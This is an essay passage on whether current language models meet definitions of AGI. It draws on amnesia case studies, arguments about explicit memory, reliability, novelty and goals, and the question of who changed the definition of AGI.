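Some failures do much more damage than others. Severe memory loss may take away most of a person's independence without lowering their IQ score. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a student with a verbal IQ of 116 who had to abandon his PhD because of persistent memory loss. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that young people with the condition can't become as independent as their peers and depend heavily on their families and teachers. A.Z., one of Scoville's patients, had a lower IQ than the student, at 96, but her memory loss was milder than H.M.'s. She left hospital and earned her living as a domestic worker.

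This is a good reason to give memory special importance, but it conflicts with the pass-every-part rule, which treats all failures alike. A more defensible rule would require a few certain abilities and most of the others.

H.M. had general intelligence, so he is a counterexample to the broader claim that general intelligence requires a pass on every part. But he could not do everything that a well-educated adult can do, so his case does not refute Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because, as the cases of amnesia show, a system could have general intelligence without meeting a common definition of AGI.

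### Whether lasting memory is essential

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that AGI requires explicit memory, which records facts and events, often after a single exposure. According to Park, language models learn more like people forming habits, through many small adjustments over many repetitions. They stop learning when training ends. Park thinks that planning, logical reasoning and awareness of one's own knowledge all depend on explicit memory.

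Part of this dispute is factual, and the part about reasoning has not held up well. Park calls it nearly impossible to solve difficult logical problems by statistical habit alone. Models have since proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so either statistical habit is enough or the models have acquired something more. To find out which, Park suggests training a model without any multiplication problems, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and testing whether it can multiply.

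Park's claim about long projects is better supported. To write a 1,000-page book or work for a year, a model must stay consistent over far more material than its context window can hold. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, while a year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. Developers can store notes outside the model and feed them back to it, but only longer trials will show how much that helps.

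The remaining disagreement is whether AGI means human-level ability across *all* cognitive tasks, as Park defines it, or *almost* all, as Chen and colleagues do. So they could agree about everything a model can and can't remember and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

A similar dispute is whether intelligence depends on how fast a system learns. Chen and colleagues write that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet would say the faster learner is more intelligent. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that a child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data a model needs. Nobody disputes that difference, so the argument is about what "intelligence" means.

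### Reliability, novelty and goals

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree with Chen and colleagues, and think that even success on many benchmarks is not enough for general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations. They say current systems are unreliable, struggle with novelty and long tasks, and have no lasting goals of their own.

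Much of this is factual, but some is out of date. They describe AI proofs as solving "isolated" open problems, which is no longer accurate. GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people need. They also cite studies from 2023 as evidence that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, but studies that old are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

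Their point about reliability has held up better. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still describes models' behaviour as often brittle, with small changes to a problem causing mistakes. What a model writes also sometimes differs from what it does as an agent. Epoch AI's trials of the two leading models on its own work also suggest that models are unreliable.

Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases. Jon, a man with developmental amnesia, is an extreme example. On his way to a laboratory, he once climbed 171 steps because the station lift was broken. He then confidently told the researchers that he had taken the lift, explaining, "I always take the lift!" So confident errors are compatible with general intelligence. But one reader of Daily Nous points out that a professor can usually say where her answers are likely to be wrong, and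 expects a model to be much worse at this. Researchers can measure that difference, but how reliable a system must be to count as AGI depends on what the term means.

The dispute about goals is almost entirely about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Conner thinks a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals when its situation changes, and that the oracle example doesn't show otherwise. Ng's test, in which a machine has to learn a job, would at least show how much the lack of initiative matters in practice.

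### Explanations that leave out intelligence

Some critics would not accept any test score as sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical prediction of the next piece of text sufficiently explains how language models behave, so we have no need to suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

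This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Researchers can also know what a model was trained to do without knowing how it does it. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then treat those signs as evidence of thought. The objection is fair when developers have trained a model for the test, but using private or unfamiliar tasks largely answers it. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. His deeper objection is that "intelligence" should mean an inner state that makes discernment possible, and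 no battery of behavioural tests could settle whether a system has that state.

### Who changed the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI to make it easier to reach. Definitions have certainly loosened on physical skills. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a generally intelligent machine to be able to both read Shakespeare and grease a car.

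But people have also made the standard harder. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess stood for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and then mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. Raising the standard was reasonable in that case because Deep Blue was so narrow.

Aguilera Briones explains why such arguments persist using an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent people can disagree endlessly over how to apply some words because those words express approval as well as describe. Calling a machine "intelligent" praises it, so people who agree on what it can do may still disagree about whether it deserves the praise.
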